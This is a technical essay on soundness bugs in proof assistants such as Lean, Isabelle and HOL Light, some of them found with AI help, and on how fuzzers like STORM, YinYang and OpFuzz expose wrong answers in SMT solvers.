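Six days before the Collatz fix, release 4.32.1 repaired a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. When the kernel checks the body of a function, it replaces the function's parameter with a temporary variable that has a meaning only during that check. A finished definition must not contain such a variable, because it could then depend on an assumption that nobody had proved. The kernel checked for these variables in ordinary definitions and theorems but not in *opaque* definitions, whose contents Lean hides from other proofs.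 According to the Lean Language Reference, the bug did not affect comparator.

The next full release, on 10 August, included these two repairs and ten other kernel changes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes five of the twelve as fixes for soundness bugs or issues and a sixth as a possible one. Of the rest, two fix no known soundness bug and four add further checks. Of the soundness bugs, only the Collatz bug and one in how the kernel recognises propositions affected comparator users.

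Lean separates propositions, which are statements to prove, from data types such as the natural numbers. It treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. Lean must therefore not allow definitions to extract data from proofs. Otherwise, if one proof of a statement stored 0 and another stored 1, their equality would imply that 0 equals 1. To apply this restriction, the kernel must identify which types are propositions. It does this using each type's universe level, which may be a formula containing variables, but it failed to recognise some formulas that can simplify to the level of propositions.

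The release also fixed a possible name clash in the rewriting of nested types described above. The kernel gives its private copies names containing `_nested`, and a metaprogram could define something with the same name. The kernel now rejects such names from users.

### The hash collision and two other routes to False

On 21 August, eleven days after this clean-up, the developers released Lean 4.33.1 with three more soundness fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with reporting all three bugs, using the company's internal models. It says each bug can be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input, so the bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

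The hash-collision bug was in the kernel's test for whether two expressions compute to the same result, as 2 + 2 and 4 do. The test sometimes misses an equality. For example, it may find that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it found by merging equal expressions into groups. Once it had merged A with B and B with C, it could also treat A and C as equal, so a result could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made before.

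Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a test case in a public collection for Lean checkers, shows how this produces a proof of False. The test relies on the recursor, a function that the kernel generates for each inductive type and that underlies proofs by induction. The recursor for natural numbers takes a result for 0 and a step that turns k and the result for k (the induction hypothesis) into a result for k + 1.

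1. The kernel compared two expressions through its groups only if they had the same hash, a short number calculated from an expression's contents. If the hashes differed, it skipped the groups.
2. The kernel builds a recursor in two passes. One works out which arguments the step takes, and the other writes the rule that applies the step.
3. The test's expressions have colliding hashes in the first of these passes, so the kernel finds a certain equality, decides that the type refers to itself, and gives the step four arguments, including an induction hypothesis.
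4. The hashes do not collide in the other pass. The kernel misses the equality and writes a rule that supplies only three arguments.
5. The step then uses whatever comes next as its missing argument. With this mismatch, the test turns a proposition into the type whose two values are true and false. By proof irrelevance, true equals false.

The bug was in at least versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. The repair stores each compared pair separately, so earlier comparisons no longer change the answer. Lean's developers also added a check on the recursors the kernel generates, which it had previously installed without checking again.

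The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that the bug in the function `is_prop` also involved proof irrelevance. The function decides whether a type is a proposition by simplifying the type's own type and checking the result. When the simplification got stuck, the kernel should have rejected the expression as malformed, but `is_prop` treated it as not a proposition. The kernel then allowed data to be read out of proofs, which it normally forbids, and this made False provable. The developers later had to repair a copy of the old check that remained in another file, although a comment beside it pointed to `is_prop`.

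Nanoda also accepted this false proof. The Collatz proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs to pass both checkers, but here one exploit was enough. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

Selsam's other report described a bug in how Lean manages memory. Lean counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has only 32 bits, so billions of references to one object could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel keep using memory it had already freed, and exploit this to prove False. The repaired version never frees an object whose counter overflows.

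The same release dealt with bugs in GMP, the outside library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 have errors that can make Lean unsound in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. Lean's developers raised the minimum GMP version and made the kernel reject numbers larger than 128 MB.

| Fault | Fixed in | Could comparator or another kernel catch it? |
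|---|---|---|
| Temporary variables left in opaque definitions | 4.32.1 | comparator not affected |
| Arguments to phantom parameters unchecked | 4.32.2 | comparator affected; nanoda has no such bug |
| Fault in the module system | 4.33.0 | comparator not affected |
| Some propositions not recognised from their level | 4.33.0 | comparator affected unless another kernel such as nanoda also checks |
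| Clash with the kernel's names for nested types | 4.33.0 | comparator not affected |
| Equality answers that depend on earlier comparisons | 4.33.1 | nanoda rejects the known exploits |
| Stuck types treated as non-propositions | 4.33.1 | nanoda accepted the false proof |
| Reference counter overflow | 4.33.1 | kernels not built on Lean's runtime not affected |
| Errors in old versions of GMP | 4.33.1 | kernels that do not use GMP catch them |

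Nine entries in two months is a lot for a component that only a few people had studied closely, but the number is high partly because people were suddenly looking hard. Most of the entries concern inductive types, propositions or the code underneath the kernel. The hash-collision bug had been in the kernel since at least 4.28.0, and the twelve changes in 4.33.0 did not remove it.

### The string function

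The string-slicing bug behind the Fermat "proof" was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits found it while testing a new code-review routine with GPT-5.6. The function `String.Pos.Raw.extract` returns the text between two positions, but it went wrong when the requested text was one byte long and at an extremely large position. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug.

The function had two faults. The compiled code could use memory it had already freed, and its result differed from the logical definition's. A developer proposed a fix for the memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and Lean's developers merged it about three hours after the report. The mismatch took another contributor five days to fix. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, contains both fixes.

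The mismatch could let Lean accept a false theorem only if the proof used compiled evaluation, usually through the tactic `native_decide`, to slice text at such an extreme position. A proof not written to exploit the bug is very unlikely to do that. Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem includes an extra one if the proof uses compiled evaluation. The bug could also affect software verified in Lean, because the proof describes the logical definition while the computer runs the compiled code, but again only at extreme positions.

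Compiled evaluation had caused trouble before. In October 2023, Skrivan and Morrison (2023) discussed an example on the Lean community's chat server in which a definition called Lean's random-bytes function as if it were a mathematical function, which must always return the same value for the same input. Morrison blocked the example by making the type that represents the outside world opaque, so users could no longer construct a value of that type and pass it to the function.

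### Large proofs since September

The proofs that people ask Lean to check have become too long to read. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, has hundreds of thousands of lines. In October, de Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that community members had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it had passed. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question.

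On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean code is about 17 million lines long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the Lean FRO said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. According to the article, a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is a good reason to use several versions, but the `is_prop` bug was in both the official kernel and nanoda, and lean4lean had copied the Collatz bug.

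Thomas and Max have bet $256 on whether experts would notice a false proof that passes comparator. Max expects that, within a year of their September post, an AI-generated proof will pass comparator, attract at least two experienced Lean programmers on the community's chat server, and still take 48 hours or more to expose. Thomas bets against this, though he too expects more soundness bugs. He thinks anyone suspicious of a proof can load its exported definitions into a fresh copy of Lean and examine them without running any of the author's code. But Kumar's trick was easy to find partly because there was little to read, and Thomas worries about exploits hidden in very large proofs, which he says would be a completely different problem.

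## Have Isabelle, HOL and other proof assistants failed less often?

After the Collatz episode, Paulson argued on his blog, Machine Logic, that Rocq and Lean put too much into their kernels, which contain rules for recursive functions and data types. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light mostly work in *higher-order logic* (HOL), a simpler logic that needs no such rules in the kernel. Instead, code outside the kernel constructs recursive functions and data types from more basic notions and proves that they behave as expected. If that code has a bug, the kernel rejects the proof. Paulson thinks this explains why the HOL systems have the better record.

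Isabelle, HOL and other proof assistants have fewer known proofs of False than Rocq. Most of the known cases involve definitions, which even a HOL system has to trust.

### Bad definitions in HOL88

HOL88, a system from the 1980s, extended Milner's LCF design. Makarius Wenzel, who manages Isabelle's releases, compared the reliability of several proof assistants on Isabelle's mailing list in 2015. He credits HOL88 with building checked definitions into the kernel, whereas LCF users had to add axioms.

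A definition should only give a new name to an existing expression. HOL88 once failed to check that the expression had no free variables, which are variables whose value nothing in the expression settles. This is enough to prove False:

1. Let x be a variable that can be True or False, and define a constant c by c = x.
2. In HOL, a theorem with a free variable holds for every value of the variable, so a user may substitute any value for x.
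3. Substituting True gives c = True, and substituting False gives c = False.
4. Therefore True = False, and since True is provable, so is False.

The remedy is to reject any definition whose expression has a free variable. But type variables, which stand for types, can cause the same problem. Suppose c means "any two members of type α are equal", where α can be any type. Then c is True if α has only one member, but False if α is the type of truth values, because True and False differ. A HOL kernel must therefore also check that every type variable in the expression appears in the type of the new constant. Makarius mentions the historic misunderstanding over this point as evidence that HOL's logic is less simple than it looks.

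Substitution is easy to get wrong. The statement "for every x there is a y different from x" is true of whole numbers. If a program replaces x by y without first renaming the existing y, it gets "there is a y different from y", which is false. In 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked on the same mailing list how well Isabelle's soundness compared with that of other systems. Adams replied that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had had problems with operations like substitution at some stage.

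Paulson also recalls a soundness bug in LCF that involved pointer equality, a quick test of whether two values are stored at the same memory address. Values at the same address must be identical, but identical formulas can also be stored at different addresses. A kernel can safely use the test to skip a slow comparison, provided it never concludes that two formulas differ because their addresses do.

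### Isabelle's overloaded definitions

Isabelle/HOL, Isabelle's version of HOL, lets one constant have a different definition for each type, a feature called *overloading*. For example, + can mean one thing for numbers and another for matrices. Kunčar and Popescu describe in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2019) how overloading repeatedly let users prove False.

Steven Obua found the first problem in Isabelle2005, which hardly checked overloaded definitions at all. It accepted two definitions of a constant c:

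- For a list, c is the opposite of its value for the pair consisting of the rest of the list and its first element.
- For a pair consisting of a list and an element, c is its value for the list with that element put back at the front.

For a list with the single element x, the first definition makes c([x]) the opposite of c([], x). The second makes c([], x) equal to c([x]), so c([x]) is its own opposite.

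Obua realised that repeatedly replacing constants by their definitions needs to stop eventually. He wrote a checker for this, but no program can decide it for every set of definitions. Makarius therefore wrote a simpler check that accepts fewer definitions, which became part of Isabelle2007.

In 2014 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found two gaps in the newer check. One was an error in how it tested for termination. Kunčar corrected it and proved the corrected version right, and Adams dates the repair to Isabelle2014. The other gap was that the check followed dependencies between constants but ignored those that passed through a type. It therefore missed this circle:

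1. Declare a constant c that is either True or False, and leave its definition for later.
2. Define a type T whose members are True and c. If c is True, T has one member, and if c is False, it has two.
3. Now define c as "T does not have exactly one member".
4. If c is True, T has one member, so c is False. If c is False, T has two members, so c is True.

Isabelle could not forbid types that depend on undefined constants, because some useful types depend on them. A red-black tree, for example, stores data in the order of its keys, so its type depends on an ordering that has no definition until the user chooses the type of the keys. Rocq avoids the problem by passing the ordering as an extra parameter. HOL types cannot take such parameters, so Isabelle has to support overloading directly.

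Kunčar and Popescu's fix tracks which constants and types each definition uses and rejects any definition that would create a cycle. They proved that definitions which pass this check and do not overlap cannot introduce a contradiction. According to the patch notes for *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, the check added no noticeable time to rebuilding Isabelle and its public library, the Archive of Formal Proofs.

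The developers still did not release the repair until Isabelle2016, because they disagreed about whether there was a bug. Makarius treated the patch as a new feature. He argued that Isabelle's manual had always described type definitions as axioms, so users were responsible for not writing nonsense. Tobias Nipkow, another of Isabelle's main developers, replied that nobody wanted or needed such circles, that the fix had been available for a year, and that certification agencies were now worried. Ramana Kumar, who would later publish the Collatz disproof, had just shown colleagues a proof of False in Isabelle2015 that produced no warnings. Makarius added the check within weeks.

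I think Nipkow had the stronger argument, because Peter Lammich wrote that he and many other users had believed the check was already there. Kunčar had searched the Isabelle distribution and the archive for such circular definitions and found none.

### Failures outside Isabelle's rules of inference

Makarius and Popescu also disagreed about what counts as Isabelle's kernel. Makarius pointed out that the code that applies inference rules does not handle definitions, and that the developers had added separate checks on them over the years. Popescu counts the rules for definitions as part of the logical kernel, wherever they are in the code. His usage is more helpful to anyone deciding whether to trust a theorem, because a bad definition in any file can make False provable.

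In 2025 a proof of False in Isabelle bypassed the kernel. It used *normalisation by evaluation*, in which Isabelle translates an expression into an ML program, runs the program and translates the result back. Isabelle accepts the result without deriving it from the rules of HOL, so an error in the translation can produce a false theorem, as with Rocq's fast evaluators.

Isabelle calls a source of unproved theorems like this an *oracle*. A Hacker News commenter noted that it is not entirely trivial to check automatically that a project has used only trusted oracles. A user who doesn't check may think the small kernel has checked every proof.

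Isabelle also checks proofs in parallel, and lets later proofs use a theorem whose proof is still being checked. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion had heard that, in the first version, a proof could rely on the theorem it was supposed to prove. This is only an anecdote, but any system that makes theorems available before their proofs are finished runs the same risk.

### HOL Light and its programming language

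HOL Light has a tiny kernel, and its author, John Harrison, verified the logic behind it and the code of its core. The verification did not cover definitions or OCaml, the language HOL Light runs in. Users also write their proofs in OCaml, so a proof can contain any OCaml code.

Adams found several ways for such code to get around the kernel. In the OCaml of the time, a program could alter text after creating it. HOL Light did not make its own copy of a constant's name, so a proof could change the name after the kernel had accepted a theorem about it. OCaml also has a function that overrides its type checker, and a user could replace the kernel with a fake one of the same name. Adams's own system, HOL Zero, copies text at 21 places in its kernel and blocks the override function. He offered $100 to anyone who found a new hole. OCaml has since made text unalterable by default.

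To show the danger, Adams changed a lemma from the Kepler proof into a false statement and got HOL Light to accept a proof of it. He printed the altered proof in his paper and challenged readers to spot the trick. He also described theorems that HOL Light proves correctly but displays misleadingly. A variable's name may contain spaces and logical symbols, so a trivial theorem can look like the claim that all numbers are equal.

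### PVS, Agda and Mizar

PVS, a proof assistant from SRI International, has no proof kernel. Its arithmetic procedures and other proof commands report directly that a goal is true, so a bug in any of them can make PVS accept a false theorem. Isabelle does have a kernel, which is the main reason to expect fewer soundness bugs in it than in PVS. David Griffioen and Marieke Huisman included soundness in their 1998 comparison of the two systems. Kunčar and Popescu call the proofs of False in early versions of PVS "folklore", which suggests that there were several but few were written down.

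There is less evidence on Agda, a relative of Rocq. Kunčar and Popescu report that it has had problems similar to Rocq's clash between termination checking and propositional extensionality. Agda's safe mode rejects axioms and features known to be dangerous, but it cannot rule out undiscovered faults.

Mizar, which has a large mathematical library, did not use an LCF-style kernel either. Adams mentions a few soundness bugs over the years, including one in version 6.3 in 2003. Only members of Mizar's user association could see the source code, so outsiders had little chance of finding more.

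### Does a smaller kernel explain the record?

Paulson's explanation fits HOL Light well. Its kernel has no evaluators, modules, universes or guard checker, the parts that account for three quarters of the entries in Rocq's list. Most of Lean's kernel bugs in the summer of 2026 concerned inductive types or the treatment of propositions, and HOL Light's kernel handles neither. Paulson (2026) adds in *Why not just use Lean?* that systems like Lean need a heavy calculation to decide whether two types are the same. Lean's hash-collision bug was in the code for such comparisons.

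Isabelle fits less well. In his 2015 comparison, Makarius scored each system from 0 to 3, with higher scores for greater reliability:

| System | Small trusted code | Safe programming language | Inference kernel | Checks on definitions | Well-understood logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| HOL88 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| HOL4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| HOL Light | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
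| Isabelle/HOL | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coq | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These are one person's estimates, from before the repair to type definitions. But they come from an Isabelle developer, who gave Isabelle the same scores as Coq on everything in the table except definitions, where Coq did better. Adams put Isabelle's core at roughly 18,000 lines and thought very few people fully understood it.

Overloading is also an exception to Paulson's principle, because Isabelle supports it directly instead of constructing it inside HOL. Isabelle's best-documented proofs of False came from overloading, so Isabelle's history supports the principle.

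Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, fits Paulson's argument less well. It also had dependent types and proof objects, yet nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its release history. Its kernel was simpler than Lean 4's, so a kernel's complexity may matter more than the kind of logic it uses. Another possible explanation is that few people were looking for bugs.

### Why Rocq and Lean users want more in the kernel

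A richer kernel can calculate directly. HOL Light's kernel can do little more than apply a function to its argument, so a longer calculation becomes a long chain of small inferences. The Rocq and Lean kernels can evaluate recursive functions, which makes *proof by reflection* practical. The user writes, in the logic, a program that decides some kind of question, and proves once that the program is correct. The kernel can then settle each such question by running the program. One defender of this method on Hacker News pointed to Georges Gonthier, who used Coq to prove the four-colour theorem.

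The Kepler proof was slow to check in HOL Light, which has the smallest kernel in the field, and it relied on a good deal of code outside that kernel. The main text took about 1.3 billion basic inference steps, which Adams says ran in about five hours together with one of the computer calculations. About 23,000 further inequalities took around 5,000 hours across some 600 separate sessions. A routine outside the kernel checked that the sessions were compatible, and then in effect added their results as an axiom. The final theorem also assumed that a list of graphs, produced by a program run in Isabelle, was complete.

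Users also want proofs that contain programs. One Hacker News commenter said that Rocq and Lean users often treat their proof assistant as a programming language with a verifier attached, and want to run the algorithms they have verified. Another commenter, who is building a proof assistant called Practal, doubted that anyone extracts programs from proofs. He said that people write the program as an ordinary definition and export that, which Isabelle also supports. He would keep the kernel small and let users add extensions to it after proving them correct.

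These arguments support fast calculation more than they support any particular design. Isabelle also offers fast evaluation, and its 2025 bug shows that users must still trust an evaluator even when it is outside the kernel.

### How hard have people looked?

Differences in scrutiny affect comparisons of bug counts between systems, as they do the counts within Rocq's list. Metamath is a deliberately simple system in which a verifier does little more than substitute and compare strings of symbols. A commenter on Hacker News still found soundness bugs in a couple of its major verifiers, and attributed them to how few people use the verifiers or read their code. He was wary of drawing conclusions about designs from reported bugs.

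Another commenter replied that Isabelle and HOL Light are among the oldest and most widely used proof assistants, and cited Amazon's 260,000 lines of Isabelle proof for the hypervisor that separates customers' virtual machines on its servers. Heavy use like this is good evidence against bugs that people trigger by accident, but much weaker evidence against bugs that need a strange input, because engineers trying to finish a proof have no reason to write one. The AI-assisted searches that found proofs of False in Rocq and Lean in 2026 targeted such inputs.

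Record-keeping also differs. Rocq has a public list of its failures, which makes them easy to count. In 2012 Adams wanted developers of LCF-style systems to publish theirs too, and in 2015 Makarius suggested a collection of odd cases for Isabelle, modelled on the "falso" package for Coq. A HOL system can look better than Rocq partly because nobody has gathered its old bugs in one place.

Paulson said in 2012 that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. In 2016 he said in *Talk on Formal Verification* that he knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. The Collatz disproof is now a counterexample of sorts, although Kumar published it to make a point.

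These remarks describe people who want their proofs to be right. In the 2015 Makarius thread, Tjark Weber pointed out that an Isabelle file can contain ML code, so nobody can trust what Isabelle displays while it processes a stranger's file. Paulson agreed that LCF-style systems allow arbitrary code to run, and said that none of their developers were writing software with "the remotest claim to satisfying any sort of security requirement".

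Isabelle can export full proofs for a separate program to check, but this still took a lot of computing resources in 2015, and Paulson regards stored proofs as a waste of memory. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), he prefers proofs that a sceptical mathematician can read, because a separate checker is "still a great heap of computer code". A reader can also notice a wrong definition, which no checker will do. But people have to rely on a checker for proofs as long as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

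## How do fuzzers find wrong answers in SMT solvers?

A short list of bugs in a proof assistant can mean that the code is good or that few people have looked. The evidence on SMT solvers is better because researchers have searched them with fuzzers, programs that test software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Around 2020, the fuzzers STORM, YinYang and OpFuzz found more than 200 soundness bugs between them, most of them in Z3. *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) reports that before that, nearly all the critical bugs in Z3 and CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5) had surfaced when an application that used the solver went wrong.

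### The test-oracle problem

A fuzzer can detect a crash without any information about the formula that caused it, but to detect a wrong answer it needs a *test oracle*, an independent way to determine the right answer. If a solver returns unsat for a random formula, for example, the tester can't tell from that result alone whether the formula has no solution or the solver missed one.

A fuzzer may produce hundreds of millions of formulas, too many for people to solve by hand. Public collections with recorded answers don't help much. The largest, the SMT-LIB benchmarks, is also used in the annual solver competition, so developers have already run their solvers on it. New formulas are more likely to expose a bug, but they have no recorded answers. The tester can compare the solver's answer with a second solver's, or construct each formula so that its answer is known in advance.

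### Comparing two solvers

In 2009 Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere presented FuzzSMT, which builds random formulas from a grammar, a set of rules for well-formed formulas. It covered arrays and bit vectors, the fixed-length binary numbers that computers work with. On its own, a tool like this finds only crashes. To find wrong answers, testers give the same formula to several solvers, a method called *differential testing*. If one solver returns sat and another returns unsat, one of them is wrong.

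Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) report in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* that FuzzSMT found 16 defects in five solvers, none in Z3. Their paper on semantic fusion differs slightly, reporting that FuzzSMT found bugs in early versions of Z3, but no soundness bugs.

Differential testing works only on features that at least two solvers share. Many solvers have their own commands and theories, and a new feature may exist in only one solver. The method also misses a bug if both solvers make the same mistake. Winterer and colleagues found a formula about text strings that has no solution, but Z3 and CVC4 both returned sat, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the bug.

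Developers who already compare solvers can still miss bugs. A developer of the solver Yices2 told Mansur and colleagues that his team runs FuzzSMT continuously on new theories and uses VoteSMT to compare Yices2 with other solvers. STORM, which does not rely on comparing solvers, still found four soundness bugs in Yices2.

Solvers improved after 2009, partly because the competition penalises wrong answers heavily, and researchers turned to the newer theory of strings. StringFuzz, from 2018, mainly looked for formulas that made solvers slow. Alexandra Bugariu and Peter Müller later generated string formulas whose correct answers followed from how they were built. They found three soundness bugs in Z3 and none in CVC4.

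### Building a formula around a known solution

Mansur and colleagues extended construction to many other theories with STORM. STORM starts from an existing formula, called a seed, and rearranges its parts so that a particular assignment of values is certain to satisfy the result.

1. STORM obtains a value for each variable, say x = 5 and y = −2.
2. It breaks the seed into parts and works out whether each is true for these values. Here "x > 3" is true and "y > 0" is false.
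3. It combines parts using "and" and "not", and works out the truth of each combination. For example, "x > 3 and y > 0" is false.
4. To assemble a test, it picks some of these formulas at random. It includes a true one as it stands and a false one with "not" in front. One possible test is "x > 3, and not (x > 3 and y > 0)".

The values x = 5 and y = −2 make every part of the test true, so the right answer is sat. If the solver returns unsat, it has a soundness bug, which can be detected without comparing its answer with another solver's.

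STORM uses Z3 to find the values in step 1, but a mistake there would do no harm, because the method works with any values. It also uses Z3 for the calculation in steps 2 and 3, which must be right. That calculation only involves replacing variables with numbers, and the researchers ran into no bugs in that part of Z3.

Every formula that STORM builds has a solution, so it can catch a wrong unsat but never a wrong sat. This is a reasonable choice for testing the solver behind a program verifier, because a wrong unsat is the error that can make the verifier accept a faulty program.

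STORM keeps the smallest parts of a seed unchanged and alters only how "and" and "not" connect them. This exposed serious bugs. In one case, the seed required a piece of text to meet two conditions, and STORM's version required it to meet at least one of them. Z3str3, an alternative string solver inside Z3, then returned unsat for a formula that has solutions. In another case, one of Z3's simplification procedures gave a wrong answer for a formula with three requirements: not B, not (not A and B), and A. It handled the equivalent formula "not B, and A" correctly.

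The researchers used 193,586 seeds from the 2019 competition and from the developers' own test suites. They tested seven solvers on 43 logics, each of which specifies the theories and types of formula allowed. STORM found 29 bugs that made a solver wrongly return unsat. The developers confirmed all of them and had fixed 19 by the time of the paper. Z3 had 23 of the bugs, Yices2 had four and MathSAT5 had two. STORM found none in CVC4, Boolector, SMTInterpol or STP.

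Of the 23 bugs found in Z3, 11 were in the main program, six were in Z3str3, five were in a new arithmetic component that Z3's developers had asked the researchers to test before adding it, and one was in an experimental branch. Finding the last six before release is a success for the method, but they never affected ordinary users.

Mansur and colleagues also measured how much STORM misses. They collected the 21 critical bugs in CVC4, Yices2 and Z3 that other people had reported between November 2019 and February 2020 and that the developers had since fixed. They removed any seed that triggered one of these bugs directly, then ran STORM on the old versions. It found six of the bugs and missed the other 15. The researchers say STORM could have prevented roughly a third of the reports, and suggest that a longer run might have found more.

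### Fusing two formulas

Semantic fusion, the method behind YinYang, combines two formulas that have the same known answer. For example, it can combine "x > 0" and "y < 0", which share no variables.

1. Both have solutions, for example x = 3 and y = −2. Joined by "and", they still have this solution, because each formula restricts only its own variable.
2. Introduce a new variable z to stand for x + y. Then x can be written as z − y, and y as z − x.
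3. Replace x in the first formula by z − y. The fused formula is "z − y > 0 and y < 0".
4. Keep y = −2 and set z = 3 + (−2) = 1. Then z − y = 1 − (−2) = 3, which is the value that x had, so z − y > 0 holds. The second part, y < 0, holds as before.

The same holds for any solutions x = a and y = b of the two original formulas. Setting z = a + b makes z − y equal to a, so replacing x with z − y doesn't change the formula's value. The fused formula must therefore be sat, and a solver that returns unsat is wrong. The fused formula is also a better test than the original pair, because a solver can deal with "x > 0" and "y < 0" separately, but the fused formula connects y and z.

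When x occurs several times in a formula, YinYang replaces a random selection of the occurrences. For example, "x > 0 and x > 1" can become "x > 0 and z − y > 1". Instead of the sum of x and y, z can also be their product, in which case division recovers x. For strings, z can be x and y joined together. If x is "foo" and y is "bar", then z is "foobar", and its first three letters are x.

Formulas without solutions need an extra step. Suppose one of them is "x > 0 and x < 0", and YinYang replaces the second x with z − y. The result, "x > 0 and z − y < 0", has a solution (x = 1, y = 1, z = 0) because nothing forces z to be the sum of x and y. YinYang therefore adds the requirement z = x + y, which forces z − y to equal x and restores the contradiction. It also joins the two formulas with "or" instead of "and", so the solver has to rule out both.

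Replacing variables was essential to triggering most of the bugs that Winterer and colleagues reported. They took the seeds behind 50 of these bugs and joined them without replacing any variables, and this triggered only five of the bugs.

YinYang can detect both wrong sat and wrong unsat answers using only one solver during the test, but it needs seeds already sorted into sat and unsat. The researchers sorted them with Z3 and checked the results with CVC4, the two solvers they were about to test. If both had been wrong about a seed, YinYang could have reported a correct answer as a bug. Developers examine each report, which makes this less serious, but the method still depends on knowing the right answers for the seeds.

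The campaign ran from July to October 2019 with 75,097 seeds, of which 46,760 were satisfiable and 28,337 unsatisfiable. YinYang generated about 800 million formulas. The researchers reported 57 bugs, of which the solvers' developers confirmed 45 and fixed 41. Twenty-nine of the confirmed bugs were soundness bugs, 24 in Z3 and five in CVC4. The other 16 were 12 crashes, three performance problems and one bug that made Z3 return unknown.

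YinYang's 24 soundness bugs in Z3 made up 16% of the 146 recorded in Z3's public bug tracker between April 2015 and October 2019. Eight of the Z3 bugs were already in version 4.5.0, released in November 2016, so they had survived almost three years of use and testing.

### Swapping operators

OpFuzz, by the same researchers, uses a simpler method: it replaces one operator in a seed formula with another of matching type. For example, ">" can become "=" or "<", because all three can compare numbers and give true or false. It can't become multiplication, which gives a number, because the solver would reject the formula before doing any reasoning.

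One of the bugs that OpFuzz found in Z3 started from this seed, in which a is a real number:

1. The seed requires 2a/a > a × a and a × a > 1.
2. OpFuzz replaces ">" by "=", so the formula now requires 2a/a = a × a = 1.
3. It replaces the multiplication in "a × a" by division, so the formula requires 2a/a = a/a = 1.

If a is not 0, then 2a/a is 2, so the formula is false. If a is 0, both fractions are 0/0. The SMT-LIB standard lets a solver choose any value for a division by zero, provided it always uses the same value for the same division. Choosing 1 for 0/0 satisfies the formula, so the right answer is sat, but Z3 returned unsat.

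Swapping an operator can change whether a formula has a solution, so the seed's answer may not hold for the new formula. OpFuzz therefore compares Z3's answer with CVC4's, which means it has the limits of differential testing. But it can make any swap that respects the types, whereas STORM and YinYang can make only changes that preserve a known answer. yinyang's documentation page *Fusion* recommends OpFuzz to people who have several suitable solvers and fusion to those who have only one.

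The program has 212 lines of Python. Winterer and colleagues ran it from September 2019 to September 2020 on 318,813 seeds, usually making 200 to 400 successive swaps on each. They reported 1,092 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 819 as unique and fixed 685. Of the confirmed bugs, 578 were in Z3 and 241 in CVC4; 501 were crashes, 184 were soundness bugs, 102 were wrong models and 32 were something else. CVC4 had 27 of the soundness bugs, although STORM had found none in it and YinYang only five, so a clean result from one fuzzer is weak evidence that a solver is sound.

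To find out why such a simple method works so well, the researchers measured how much of each solver's code ran on 1,000 seeds, and again after 300 swaps on each seed. The share of lines that ran rose only from 33.2% to 33.5% in Z3 and from 28.5% to 28.8% in CVC4, so the swaps mostly ran the same code on different data. Programmers often use this measure, called code coverage, to judge how thorough a set of tests is, but here it is almost no help in estimating how many bugs remain.

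### From a failing formula to a bug report

A fuzzer may generate a formula tens of thousands of characters long, and developers need a short one to find the fault. If the formula crashes the solver, a program can keep deleting parts of it as long as the crash persists. This is not safe for wrong answers. If the solver answers unsat for a sat formula, deleting a separate requirement is harmless, but other deletions can leave a formula that has no solution, so unsat becomes the correct answer.

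STORM avoids this by rerunning its generator with tighter size limits, so each shorter formula has a solution by construction. In a test on 19 bugs, this cut the median formula length by 86%. The other two campaigns used C-Reduce, a tool for shrinking C programs that also works on solver input. OpFuzz's reported formulas averaged 426 bytes, although the largest had 23,770.

Fuzzers also produce many formulas that trigger the same bug. The fuzzer BanditFuzz found 1,600 formulas on which four solvers disagreed, but its researchers did not reduce them or remove duplicates, so nobody knows how many distinct bugs they represent. In the OpFuzz campaign, the researchers grouped crashes by where in the code they occurred. For wrong answers and wrong models, they reported one formula per theory, waited for the developers to fix the bug, and then reran the remaining formulas. They treated any that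 still failed as evidence of another bug. Even so, the developers marked 106 of the 1,092 reports as duplicates. They rejected another 122 because the testers had configured the solver wrongly.

### What the bug counts measure

| | STORM | YinYang | OpFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answer | a known solution | two formulas with the same known answer | a second solver |
| Detectable wrong answers | unsat | sat and unsat | sat and unsat, if the solvers disagree |
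| Solvers tested | seven | Z3 and CVC4 | Z3 and CVC4 |
| Confirmed bugs of all kinds | no figure | 45 | 819 |
| Soundness bugs | 29 | 29 | 184 |
| of these, in Z3 | 23 | 24 | 157 |
| of these, in CVC4 | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Crashes | no figure | 12 | 501 |
| Wrong models | no figure | no figure | 102 |

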